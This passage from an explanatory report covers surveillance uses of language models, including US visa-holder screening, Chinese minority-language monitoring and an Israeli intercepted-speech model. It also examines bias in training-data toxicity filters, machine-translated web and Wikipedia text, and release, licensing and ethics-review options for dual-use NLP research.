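ICE has also sought sentiment analysis of posts about itself. The Intercept points out that a post hostile to ICE isn't against the law. Translation can make emotion scores even less reliable, but even an accurate tool would give the agency a list of critics, most of whom had probably done nothing illegal.

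### Screening visa holders

Since 2025, the US government has greatly expanded its screening of visa holders' social media. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the programme in detail. The United Automobile Workers (UAW), which represents many university staff, brought the case with two other unions. The complaint gives one side's allegations, but it also cites government cables, public announcements and sworn testimony.

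In March 2025, the State Department sent a cable telling consular officers to check the social media of certain applicants for student and exchange visas. It warned that posts showing a "hostile attitude" towards US culture or institutions might make an applicant ineligible. The department extended the checks to all student and exchange visa applicants in June, and to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their dependants in December.

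The testimony describes a separate effort to find people already in the country. DHS assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts and gave them thousands of names. The analysts wrote reports on individuals, which could mention phrases such as "Free Palestine", and DHS sent some of the reports to the State Department for possible visa revocation.

One report concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home. A DHS spokeswoman accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda and promoting antisemitism on social media. There is strong evidence that online monitoring contributed to his arrest, but the testimony about the report describes an analyst's findings and doesn't attribute them to an emotion score.

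It is less clear how much AI contributed to choosing the targets. The complaint cites an Axios report, based on information from senior State Department officials, that the programme included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to explain how people were identified but said officials were looking for more.

Monitoring all of the roughly 55 million people who hold US visas would require some automation. If an analyst took ten minutes to check each person once, the work would take about 4,600 analysts a full year. Software that ranks accounts could reduce the work to a manageable amount, but it would also determine whose posts the analysts read. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of visa holders, the errors would affect 550,000 people.

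The unions say members have deleted accounts, stopped posting about certain subjects and avoided union activity. People can react this way whether or not the software works, as long as they believe an official might see their posts and misunderstand or dislike them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions also challenge a requirement that people in the country make their profiles public when they reapply for visas.

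The government asked the court to dismiss the case. One dispute was whether the unions had standing, meaning an injury of their own that a court could remedy. Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the unions cited a recent Supreme Court ruling to support their standing. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), the digital rights group that represents the unions. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) calls this the unions' first major ruling. A court deciding such a motion generally assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that they are.

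*Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports another ruling on the penalties. In August 2026, Judge Noël Wise found policies of deporting foreign students for their speech unconstitutional. Stanford University's student newspaper had brought the case, saying some international students were afraid to speak out, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. The decision does not depend on whether an analyst or a classifier found the speech.

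The testimony about the Tiger Team came from a third case, brought by the American Association of University Professors. The case was still before an appeals court on 29 October 2026, when the government filed its latest brief, which is listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

### Chinese models for minority languages

A state that wants to monitor a minority will struggle if few of its officials can read the minority's language. *The party’s AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how China is using language models to overcome this. According to the institute's summary in The Strategist, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, the Chinese government funds and encourages research on models for languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and the models' explicit purpose is to monitor and control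 what people say online in China and abroad.

The Human Rights Foundation, which worked on the report with ASPI, describes the development and testing of sentiment analysis in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Tibetan Review quotes one laboratory as wanting to build "internet public opinion monitoring and sentiment analysis technology". The laboratory claims to have large knowledge databases in more than ten minority languages, but this is little evidence of how well its software recognises criticism in any of them.

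The same article reports that SunshineGLM V1.0, a Tibetan model with hundreds of billions of parameters, launched in Lhasa on 19 November 2025. China's official news agency announced the launch. Another project aims to monitor minority languages, but that does not show that the police use SunshineGLM.

According to an interview in Global Issues, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), China is spreading its minority-language monitoring software through countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, and so extending its reach to Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad. The interview also mentions that Chinese companies have installed surveillance and "safe city" systems in more than 100 countries. Those installations may make the claim more plausible, but they do not necessarily include software that can process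 Tibetan or Uyghur.

The evidence is therefore strongest on the state's aims and its support for development. To prove that a model harmed someone, an investigator would need to connect its output to a decision, such as an official choosing to question a man because the software had flagged his post.

Better support for Tibetan could also let a patient read a medical leaflet in her own language, or a farmer ask about a benefit without finding a Chinese speaker to write the letter. But officials can also use a model that can process Tibetan to search posts that nobody previously had time to read.

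Alastruey and colleagues found that many models understand a small language but can't yet generate it well, so surveillance may become practical before these services do. The patient also needs almost every sentence of the leaflet to be right, while an official looking for critics can use a rough ranking.

Leaving a language unsupported would protect its speakers from some surveillance, but it would also deny them services and make it harder for platforms to find attacks on them, as Facebook's failures in Burmese showed. Whether better support protects or exposes people depends largely on who can read their posts and what those readers can do to them.

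### Intercepted Arabic speech

Military agencies can apply language models to private calls as well as public posts. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was building a model from millions of intercepted conversations. The magazine investigated jointly with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

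The model was meant to understand spoken Arabic, especially the Palestinian and Lebanese dialects. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, the aim was a chatbot that could answer questions about the people the unit monitored. Training the model on the dialects could avoid some errors that arise when a system first converts speech into standard Arabic or Hebrew.

The evidence that the project existed is fairly strong. A former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen it revealed part of it in a public talk, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. But +972 Magazine described the tool as still in development and wrote that it "could accelerate" incrimination and arrest, which doesn't show that it has led to an arrest.

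Stronger claims have been made about a separate system, a cloud platform for storing intercepted calls. Three sources from Unit 8200 said the platform had helped prepare deadly airstrikes, according to a report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft later ended the unit's access to some of its technology after concluding that the unit had broken its terms by storing surveillance data there (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Microsoft's decision supports the reports of mass storage, but the link to airstrikes rests on the unnamed sources. Neither the decision nor the sources' account is evidence that the language model selected a target.

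A chatbot for intelligence officers would also make errors harder to notice. An officer who asks whether a man has discussed an attack may receive a fluent summary of hundreds of calls that presents a joke or a misheard word as a plan. The officer would need to hear the recording and know the dialect before acting on the answer.

With a more accurate model, Israeli police might not have arrested the construction worker for writing "good morning". Such a model would also make it easier to search millions of private conversations for people who criticise the army, including people who have never threatened anyone.

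## When filtered and translated text becomes training data

A wrong flag or a bad translation can still have effects after the original post is gone, because developers train language models on text collected from the web. They use toxicity filters to help choose which pages to include, and a mistranslated page that stays online may end up in a model's training data. If developers then build the next filter or translator from that model, the new system may repeat the original mistake without their knowing.

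### What a list of bad words removed

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. One widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), draws on a snapshot from April 2019 and includes only pages that a language detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be in English. Its builders deleted very short lines and discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word on a list of "bad" words, such as "sex" or "porn". The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

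Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. It removed 42 per cent of the pages that a program classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those it associated with Hispanic writers, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

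The researchers also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample checked by hand, 22 per cent of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were not sexual or offensive, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

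The dialect figures depend on a program developed for tweets, which works badly on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of African American English check C4 pages that the program had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the pages to which the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without such features were lists of search terms and artists' names. Before the word list was applied, nearly 15 per cent of the pages classed as African American English overlapped with hip hop lyrics. A list of swear words will remove explicit lyrics, so it may have removed much less than 42 per cent of everyday writing in the dialect.

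### Less toxic models and their cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering training data affects a model. They trained one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 that excluded pages scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API. The strictest threshold left 22 per cent of the pages.

Filtering made the models less toxic. The researchers gave the original model the openings of harmless texts and asked for 25 continuations of each. For 44 per cent of the texts, at least one continuation was toxic. With the strictest filter, this fell to 17 per cent. Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, including after prompts in African American English.

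The filtered model was also worse at predicting text. Its loss, the same average −log P per token that was used earlier to train translators, rose by 0.17 on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on the pages most likely to be. The typical probability it gave the correct next token therefore fell by 16 per cent on the first group and 59 per cent on the second. The loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets. It also rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well.

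In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar drawback when they detoxified GPT-2, an already trained model, by training it further on harmless text or steering its output. They measured perplexity (e raised to the loss), which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One steering method increased perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

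With another method, stronger steering made the problem worse. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400. That setting is extreme, but crowdworkers also noticed that detoxified models tended to change the subject when continuing tweets in the dialect. Xu and colleagues blame toxicity data in which the dialect is associated with abuse, as described earlier.

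### Are newer filters better?

The 2021 models were tiny by current standards, but simple filters remain common. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers remove only a small amount of harmful text, which they identify by web address or explicit profanity. Filtering by address also causes errors. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found popular blogging platforms on commonly used blocklists.

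Other developers use classifiers. For the model in *Apertus* (2025), a program converts each page into numbers that represent its content, and a separate classifier for each of nine languages uses these numbers to score the page for toxicity. The developers then remove the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pages in each language. This share is the same however many pages are actually toxic. If 1 per cent of the pages in one language are toxic, at least four in five of the removed pages are not toxic. If 10 per cent are toxic in another, at least half of the toxic pages stay in the training data.

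Deas and colleagues tested 16 recent filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to web pages classed as African American English than to pages in white-aligned English, which makes those filters more likely to remove the African American English pages. However, the researchers selected pages to which the dialect program gave a probability of at least 0.8, and their own annotators had rarely found the dialect in C4 text that scored in that range. The researchers also compared average scores instead of counting removed pages. The result is a good reason to test a filter before using it, but it does not show how much genuine dialect these filters remove.

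In a separate test, most of the filters gave higher ratings to transcripts of conversations between speakers of African American English than to tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so a developer who wants everyday use of the dialect in a training collection may have to look for it as well as change the filter.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to pages from Common Crawl. The C4 word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Pornography explains part of this gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 per cent of mentions of any group. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now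 rarely disclose enough about their filters for others to reproduce them.

In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that filters had flagged. One classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so typical flags may be more accurate. The audit also reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 word list flagged 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they greatly overstate the chance that the list would remove an ordinary mention of either group.

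### When toxic examples help

A model trained on some abusive text may be easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They then steered the models away from toxicity by finding a direction in their internal numbers that corresponds to it and shifting the numbers the other way. They argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so steering disturbs those concepts too.

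The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on two tests, scored from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary text. Lower is better throughout.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic data | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic data | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
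| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, toxic training data made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same data cut toxicity by more than half on ToxiGen, a test about minority groups, with almost no increase in loss. The advantage was smaller on the other test, and it disappeared when Li and colleagues steered hard enough to raise the loss to about 2.85. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering, since anyone who downloads the model and runs it without steering gets the more toxic version.

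Strong evidence still supports filtering. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduced toxicity up to tenfold by suppressing the influence of harmful tokens during training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked dangerous knowledge and resisted later tampering. It suggests that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from few documents, than for toxicity, which a model may need to recognise in order to avoid. A developer could therefore remove instructions for making a pathogen but keep some insults. None of these results shows whether the models would still understand minority dialects.

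### The filtering loop

If developers use a filtered model to build the next filter, the loop has four links.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A filter removes more text by or about a minority | Measured, though the dialect figures are uncertain |
| A model trained on the rest predicts such text less well | Measured by Welbl and colleagues |
| A toxicity classifier built on that model is less accurate | Measured overall, but not by dialect |
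| The classifier removes still more of the minority's text from the next collection | Inferred |

For the third link, Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on their most heavily filtered model. It had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the original model. The drop is modest and may not affect dialects differently. No study described here tests the whole loop, and developers can avoid it by building the next filter from a different model. Reusing the old filter's flags as labels, a risk discussed earlier, would preserve its errors more directly.

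### How much of the web is machine-translated?

Filters remove text that models could have learned from, and machine translation adds text that no speaker wrote. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much machine-translated text is on the web. They started with pairs of sentences from Common Crawl that a program had matched as translations, then joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, the pairs "hello"/"hola" and "hello"/"olá" become one set in three languages. The resulting sets contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

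Of the translated sentences the researchers found, 57.1 per cent belonged to sets in three or more languages. This percentage does not apply to the whole web. Only 9.4 per cent of the English sentences and 17.5 per cent of the French sentences in the underlying crawl had any translation.

The researchers inferred machine translation from low translation quality, which they measured with a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Sentences available in two languages scored 74.5 on average, and those available in eight or more scored 68.3. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data were available in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. The builders of another collection told the researchers that simple rules for detecting translation plug-ins filtered out most of their translated text in smaller languages, which supports the inference.

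The content was often poor even before translation. Short, predictable sentences were more common in the large sets of translations, and many came from English articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners or deciding to be happy. Thompson and colleagues suspect that site owners translate these articles in bulk to earn advertising revenue. A model for a small language may therefore learn much of its vocabulary from poor articles like these.

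The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, so they are weak evidence about today's web. The matching program is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which could inflate the figures. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) checked more directly, using web addresses to find automatically generated versions of multilingual sites in the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual counterpart of C4. It classed 29.8 per cent of the pages as machine-translated.

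### Wikipedia in small languages

Wikipedia is an attractive source of training data for languages with little other text online. But MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition when he took it over. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had published virtually every page, according to the article as quoted in Feedbagel's *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages*. Wehr had also noticed more and more articles that seemed to have been pasted from machine translators.

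Volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-translated text. Both figures are rough estimates by people who had looked at the articles.

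*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles and flagged 44 that were either created with Wikipedia's translation tool or created or mostly edited by accounts whose names suggested they were bots. The flags don't measure quality, because a Swahili speaker may have carefully corrected a flagged article.

Deleting bad articles, as Wehr did, keeps them away from readers and out of future training data. It also leaves a small language with a very small encyclopedia until speakers write new pages.

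### Do these pages make later models worse?

There is some direct evidence that translated text can make worse training data. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites earlier experiments by the same researchers on Arabic Wikipedia editions, in which models trained on articles made by bots or by translating templates did worse than models trained on human-written articles. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered all the non-English editions and found that models trained on the remaining text largely matched or outperformed those trained on the unfiltered text. The gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions. But the filter also removed placeholder pages and text in the wrong language, so the removal of translated text is only one possible reason for the gains.

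Machine-translated text can also help train models. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) trained small models on English text translated into Indonesian or Tamil, then on genuine text in the same language. These models did better than models trained on the same amount of genuine text but no translations. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) translated good English sources to make training data for other languages.

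These developers chose what to translate and knew which text was synthetic, but someone who downloads a small Wikipedia edition may not know how its text was chosen or which parts are synthetic. The Indonesian and Tamil study also found that simplifying the English before translation made models worse at predicting genuine text. The short, predictable sentences that Thompson and colleagues found might have the same effect, although the study did not include them.

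| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Machine translations enter training collections | Measured, with uncertain totals |
| Models trained on poor translations do worse | Measured in some cases, while selected translations can help |
| Translators built from those models make more errors | Inferred |
| People publish the new errors, and later models learn them | Publication observed, further decline inferred |

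Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects AI models for small languages to reflect whatever their Wikipedias contain. That is plausible, but better machine translation could also improve the new pages. Whether a language's Wikipedia and AI models keep making each other worse depends on how quickly bad text accumulates compared with genuine writing and corrections.

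### Breaking the loops

Labels showing where text came from would let developers exclude machine translations or use them deliberately. Wikipedia already marks articles that people create with its translation tool, but not those where someone pastes in text from elsewhere. Other websites would have to label their translations too, but those that publish them in bulk for advertising revenue have little reason to do so.

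Developers can try to detect unlabelled translations, for example by looking for sentences that appear in many languages. However, according to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), detectors often fail on new subjects or translation systems, particularly in low-resource languages. Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 pages are machine-translated, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Removing the flagged pages reduces the share of translations from 30 to 4.5 per cent, but also discards 7,000 pages that people wrote. If most of those 7,000 pages are in a regional dialect, the detector filters out dialect text, as the C4 word list did.

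Native speakers can make better judgements, and collections in small languages can be small enough for them to check in full. The Yiddish part of mC4 has about 143,500 pages. At one minute each, one person could check them all in about 60 working weeks, a modest cost for an AI company. Nobody could check every page in English, so reviewers would have to check samples.

Developers should also test toxicity filters on text that dialect speakers have confirmed as genuine, and report how much of each variety the filter removes at the threshold they use. They could keep the removed pages available to auditors. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of the C4 word list only because they could compare versions of the collection made with and without the list.

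## Limiting misuse through release decisions, licences and review

Once researchers publish a classifier or a set of labelled texts, anyone can copy it, and the researchers have no practical way to recall the copies. Most chances to limit misuse therefore come before release, when researchers choose a task, collect data, and decide what to publish and on what terms.

### What researchers do about misuse

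Kaffee and colleagues surveyed NLP professionals between April and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of 256 participants, 48 completed the survey. Among these, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8 per cent said they took no steps. The most common precaution, which 22.7 per cent mentioned, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. (Neither of these last two figures matches a whole number of people out of 48, so the total for that question was probably different.)

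The sample is small and unrepresentative. Only three respondents worked in Asia and one in Africa, and people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey. If so, the 77 per cent overstates the field's concern, and it is more striking that almost a third did nothing. Some of them rejected the whole subject, including one who wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Others may have had a good reason, since a program that splits sentences into words needs few precautions.

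Respondents mostly thought about misuse while developing ideas or writing papers, and less after publication, when other people can start using the work. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support.

Van Miltenburg's later survey of text-generation researchers received 23 responses from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people. It did not measure how many took precautions, so it can't show whether practice has changed since 2022. Seven respondents thought some research topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, including impersonation, manipulation and military uses. Another respondent remarked that nobody is forced to use AI. Van Miltenburg replied that other people's use can still affect those who avoid it, as when police run an exile's posts through a translator.

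### Eight questions about one release

Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers to their survey into a checklist of eight yes-or-no questions, which they want conferences to add to their existing ethics forms. To illustrate its use, suppose a university team has built an emotion classifier for a language whose 300,000 speakers are a minority the police watch closely. Native speakers labelled 20,000 social media posts to train it. The team wants to help a crisis line and plans to publish the classifier and the posts.

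| What the checklist asks | The team's answer | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Did you outline the intended use? | Yes, crisis support | Who makes sure that users keep to it |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes, police could search for anger about evictions | How likely this is |
| Could it have military applications? | Yes, an army could track morale in a town it occupies | Whether the army needs this classifier to do so |
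| Could it harm or oppress a group? | Yes, the speakers themselves | Whether the benefit to them is greater |
| Could it help someone manipulate people? | Yes, a campaigner could test which posts provoke most anger | Whether to publish all the labels |
| Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | No | Which resources would help |
| Did your institution train you about misuse? | No | Whether to wait for training |
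| Did an ethics board review it for dual use and approve it? | No, the board considered only the annotators and the people who wrote the posts | Whether to publish without such a review |

The checklist is useful because a team that has spent two years thinking about suicide prevention could easily forget that the police might use its work. But the four questions about harmful uses cover only what someone could do. A film-review classifier would also get a "yes" for surveillance, since officials could run it on political posts. The team can answer all eight questions honestly and still not know whether to publish the posts, the classifier, both or neither.

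The eight questions also leave out harm from error, because Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as malicious reuse. If the classifier labels a regional expression of despair as a joke, the crisis line may leave someone waiting, and the team would not have learned of this risk by answering the questions.

Kaffee and colleagues defend a short checklist by citing experience in medicine, where simple checklists have been most effective at reducing human error. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a surgeon can check whether the right patient is on the table, while a team using the checklist has to predict what strangers will do with its work.

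### Choosing a task and documenting it

Researchers can refuse a task. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. One described a client that wanted what it called "object tracking" in videos of garment workers. The videos showed people working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and she worried that the software would report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept postponing the project until the client went away, though the client may have hired someone else.

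Changing a task can reduce misuse without giving up all the benefits, as abandoning it would. The invented team could label only signs of immediate danger, such as a plan to die, and leave out anger. The crisis line would lose little, since it mainly needs to know whom to answer first, and the classifier would be much less useful to police looking for angry tenants. A lender searching for desperate people might still find it useful.

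Such changes are easiest before the annotators start work. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021) therefore proposes a document for each task, such as emotion recognition, that researchers would read before building anything. The document would discuss why anyone should automate the task and how people could abuse the result. Model cards and datasheets, the usual documents, describe a finished model or dataset and its intended uses. Mohammad warns that the people who write them have an incentive to present their own work favourably and may fall back on stock phrases.

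Documentation mostly protects people from error. If the model card states that all the posts came from adults, the crisis line knows to test the classifier on teenagers' messages first. The police can ignore the section on intended use, and the accuracy figures may even help them.

### Restricting access

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argues that some results are too dangerous to share freely, and describes levels of sharing between secrecy and full release. They range from the idea alone, through pseudocode and a detailed paper, to training data, trained models, source code and a finished product. Misusing the work takes more skill when researchers share less of it.

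The team could publish a paper and give the classifier only to applicants it has vetted. Suppose its vetting catches nine out of ten applicants who want the classifier for surveillance. If ten such applicants apply and the outcomes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets a copy and can pass it on. Running the classifier on the team's own server would be safer, because the team could cut off a user who turned out to be working for the police. But the crisis line would then have to send its callers' messages to the university.

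OpenAI tried a gradual release with GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) reports that the company first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the model for propaganda. Some critics dismissed this caution as publicity. OpenAI released the larger versions over nine months, while it and other organisations studied the effects, and it found minimal evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or there may have been little misuse to prevent, but we can't tell which without a comparable model released all at once.

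Withholding the classifier would also deny it to people with good intentions. A second crisis line might fail the vetting because it is new and has no university partner. Outside researchers could not check whether the classifier misreads a dialect, and speakers of the language would have to trust a team that had labelled their neighbours' feelings.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A use-based licence lets a developer publish a model but forbid particular uses, such as harassment or disinformation. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). A follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing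 site. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 per cent had a use-based one and 61.5 per cent had a conventional open-source one, which allows any use.

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of use-based licences as growing. Their figures imply roughly 78,000 models with such licences, about twice the 2023 count. But they also cite a share of over 20 per cent for the end of 2023, so if the two studies counted in the same way, that share has since fallen.

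The restrictions often disappear when someone builds on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the links from a model to a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Where the model's licence restricted its use, only 0.4 per cent of links led to a project with the same kind of licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar loss of restrictions when people adapt one model to make another, even though the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes them on to include a copy of its terms.

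These studies examine licence labels and do not measure misuse. A programmer who ignores a translation model's terms may use it only for something harmless, such as translating recipes, and many projects name a model whose licence users can look up on Hugging Face. Still, if the hypothetical team forbids political surveillance, a company that finds the classifier inside another product may never learn of the restriction.

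The team would also struggle to learn of a breach. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking whether people obey such licences are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a program contains a model, but is less able to establish how someone uses the model. A licence may deter a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will hardly deter a secret police force, which doesn't publish its code and has little reason to fear a lawsuit in its own country's courts.

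Restrictions can also deter legitimate users. A clause against "surveillance" could worry a human-rights group that wants to monitor threats against a minority. Open-source advocates go further and hold that everyone should be free to run software for any purpose.

### Ethics boards and technical limits

University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. For the emotion classifier, a board might ask whether the annotators were likely to find the posts distressing, but not how police might use the classifier. Kaffee and colleagues describe an Ethics and Society Review board, proposed by Bernstein and others, which would examine a project's wider effects when researchers submit their proposal. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals, though a better proposal may not prevent later misuse.

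The timing is sensible, since the team could still drop the anger label at that stage. But a strict requirement for board approval would be hard on researchers in companies, who may have no board to ask, as respondents to van Miltenburg's survey pointed out.

A developer can also make a model harder to repurpose. An engineer in Widder and Nafus's study said his team had removed tools that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work. Kaffee and colleagues cite a method by Henderson and others for blocking particular tasks within a language model.

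Blocking a task can't do much to prevent misuse of the emotion classifier, because its protective and harmful uses involve the same task. The crisis line and the police would both use it to find distressed or angry messages.

### When a general-purpose model can do the task

Anyone can now ask a language model to label emotions in English posts, so withholding an English emotion classifier would protect almost nobody. Use-based licences are similarly easy to avoid. Llama's terms forbid facilitating harassment, but model families such as Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi have no such clauses.

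A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control over its use than one that releases it for download. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the protest-monitoring tool described earlier because it could see what their users were asking for. The tool was meant to run on a downloaded model, which OpenAI could not control. Looking for misuse also means examining customers' messages, including those from dissidents and people in despair.

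Release decisions matter more where general-purpose models are weak. If current models process the minority's language poorly, the team's 20,000 labelled posts may be the best material available for improving them. Withholding the posts could then delay the police by years, but it would also leave the crisis line with no good substitute for them. As general-purpose models improve, withholding the data will hinder the police less, and the crisis line will depend on it less.

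### Responsibility along the supply chain

Widder and Nafus object that ethics checklists assume engineers can see and control what happens to their work. Software developers usually build systems from self-contained modules, which they can use without knowing the details inside. This saves much effort, but it also encourages developers to treat the consequences of their work as someone else's responsibility.

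One interviewee had assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had built it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and said that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Each of these views is understandable, but if everyone in the chain shares them, nobody checks whether a hospital's patients can trust the translation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites these interviews and raises the same concern.

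An ethics checklist can become another separate task that a company hands to someone else. Some of the interviewed engineers' companies gave ethics paperwork to contractors, including, in one case, a team's first model card. The researchers found some of the interviewees through existing contacts, so the study is better evidence of how responsibility can get lost than of how often this happens.

Kaffee and colleagues reply that checklists are only a starting point for researchers who are new to the subject. That is a fair defence of the eight questions, but the questions don't reach the people who use the classifier after its release. Widder and Nafus suggest letting later users add what they learn to a model card, having customers question their suppliers, and writing obligations into contracts. More radically, developers could stop making general-purpose modules and build for one community,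 with its members. The invented team could work only with the crisis line and correct the classifier as volunteers report mistakes, but this would be slower and would leave other organisations without the classifier.

### Who may decide?

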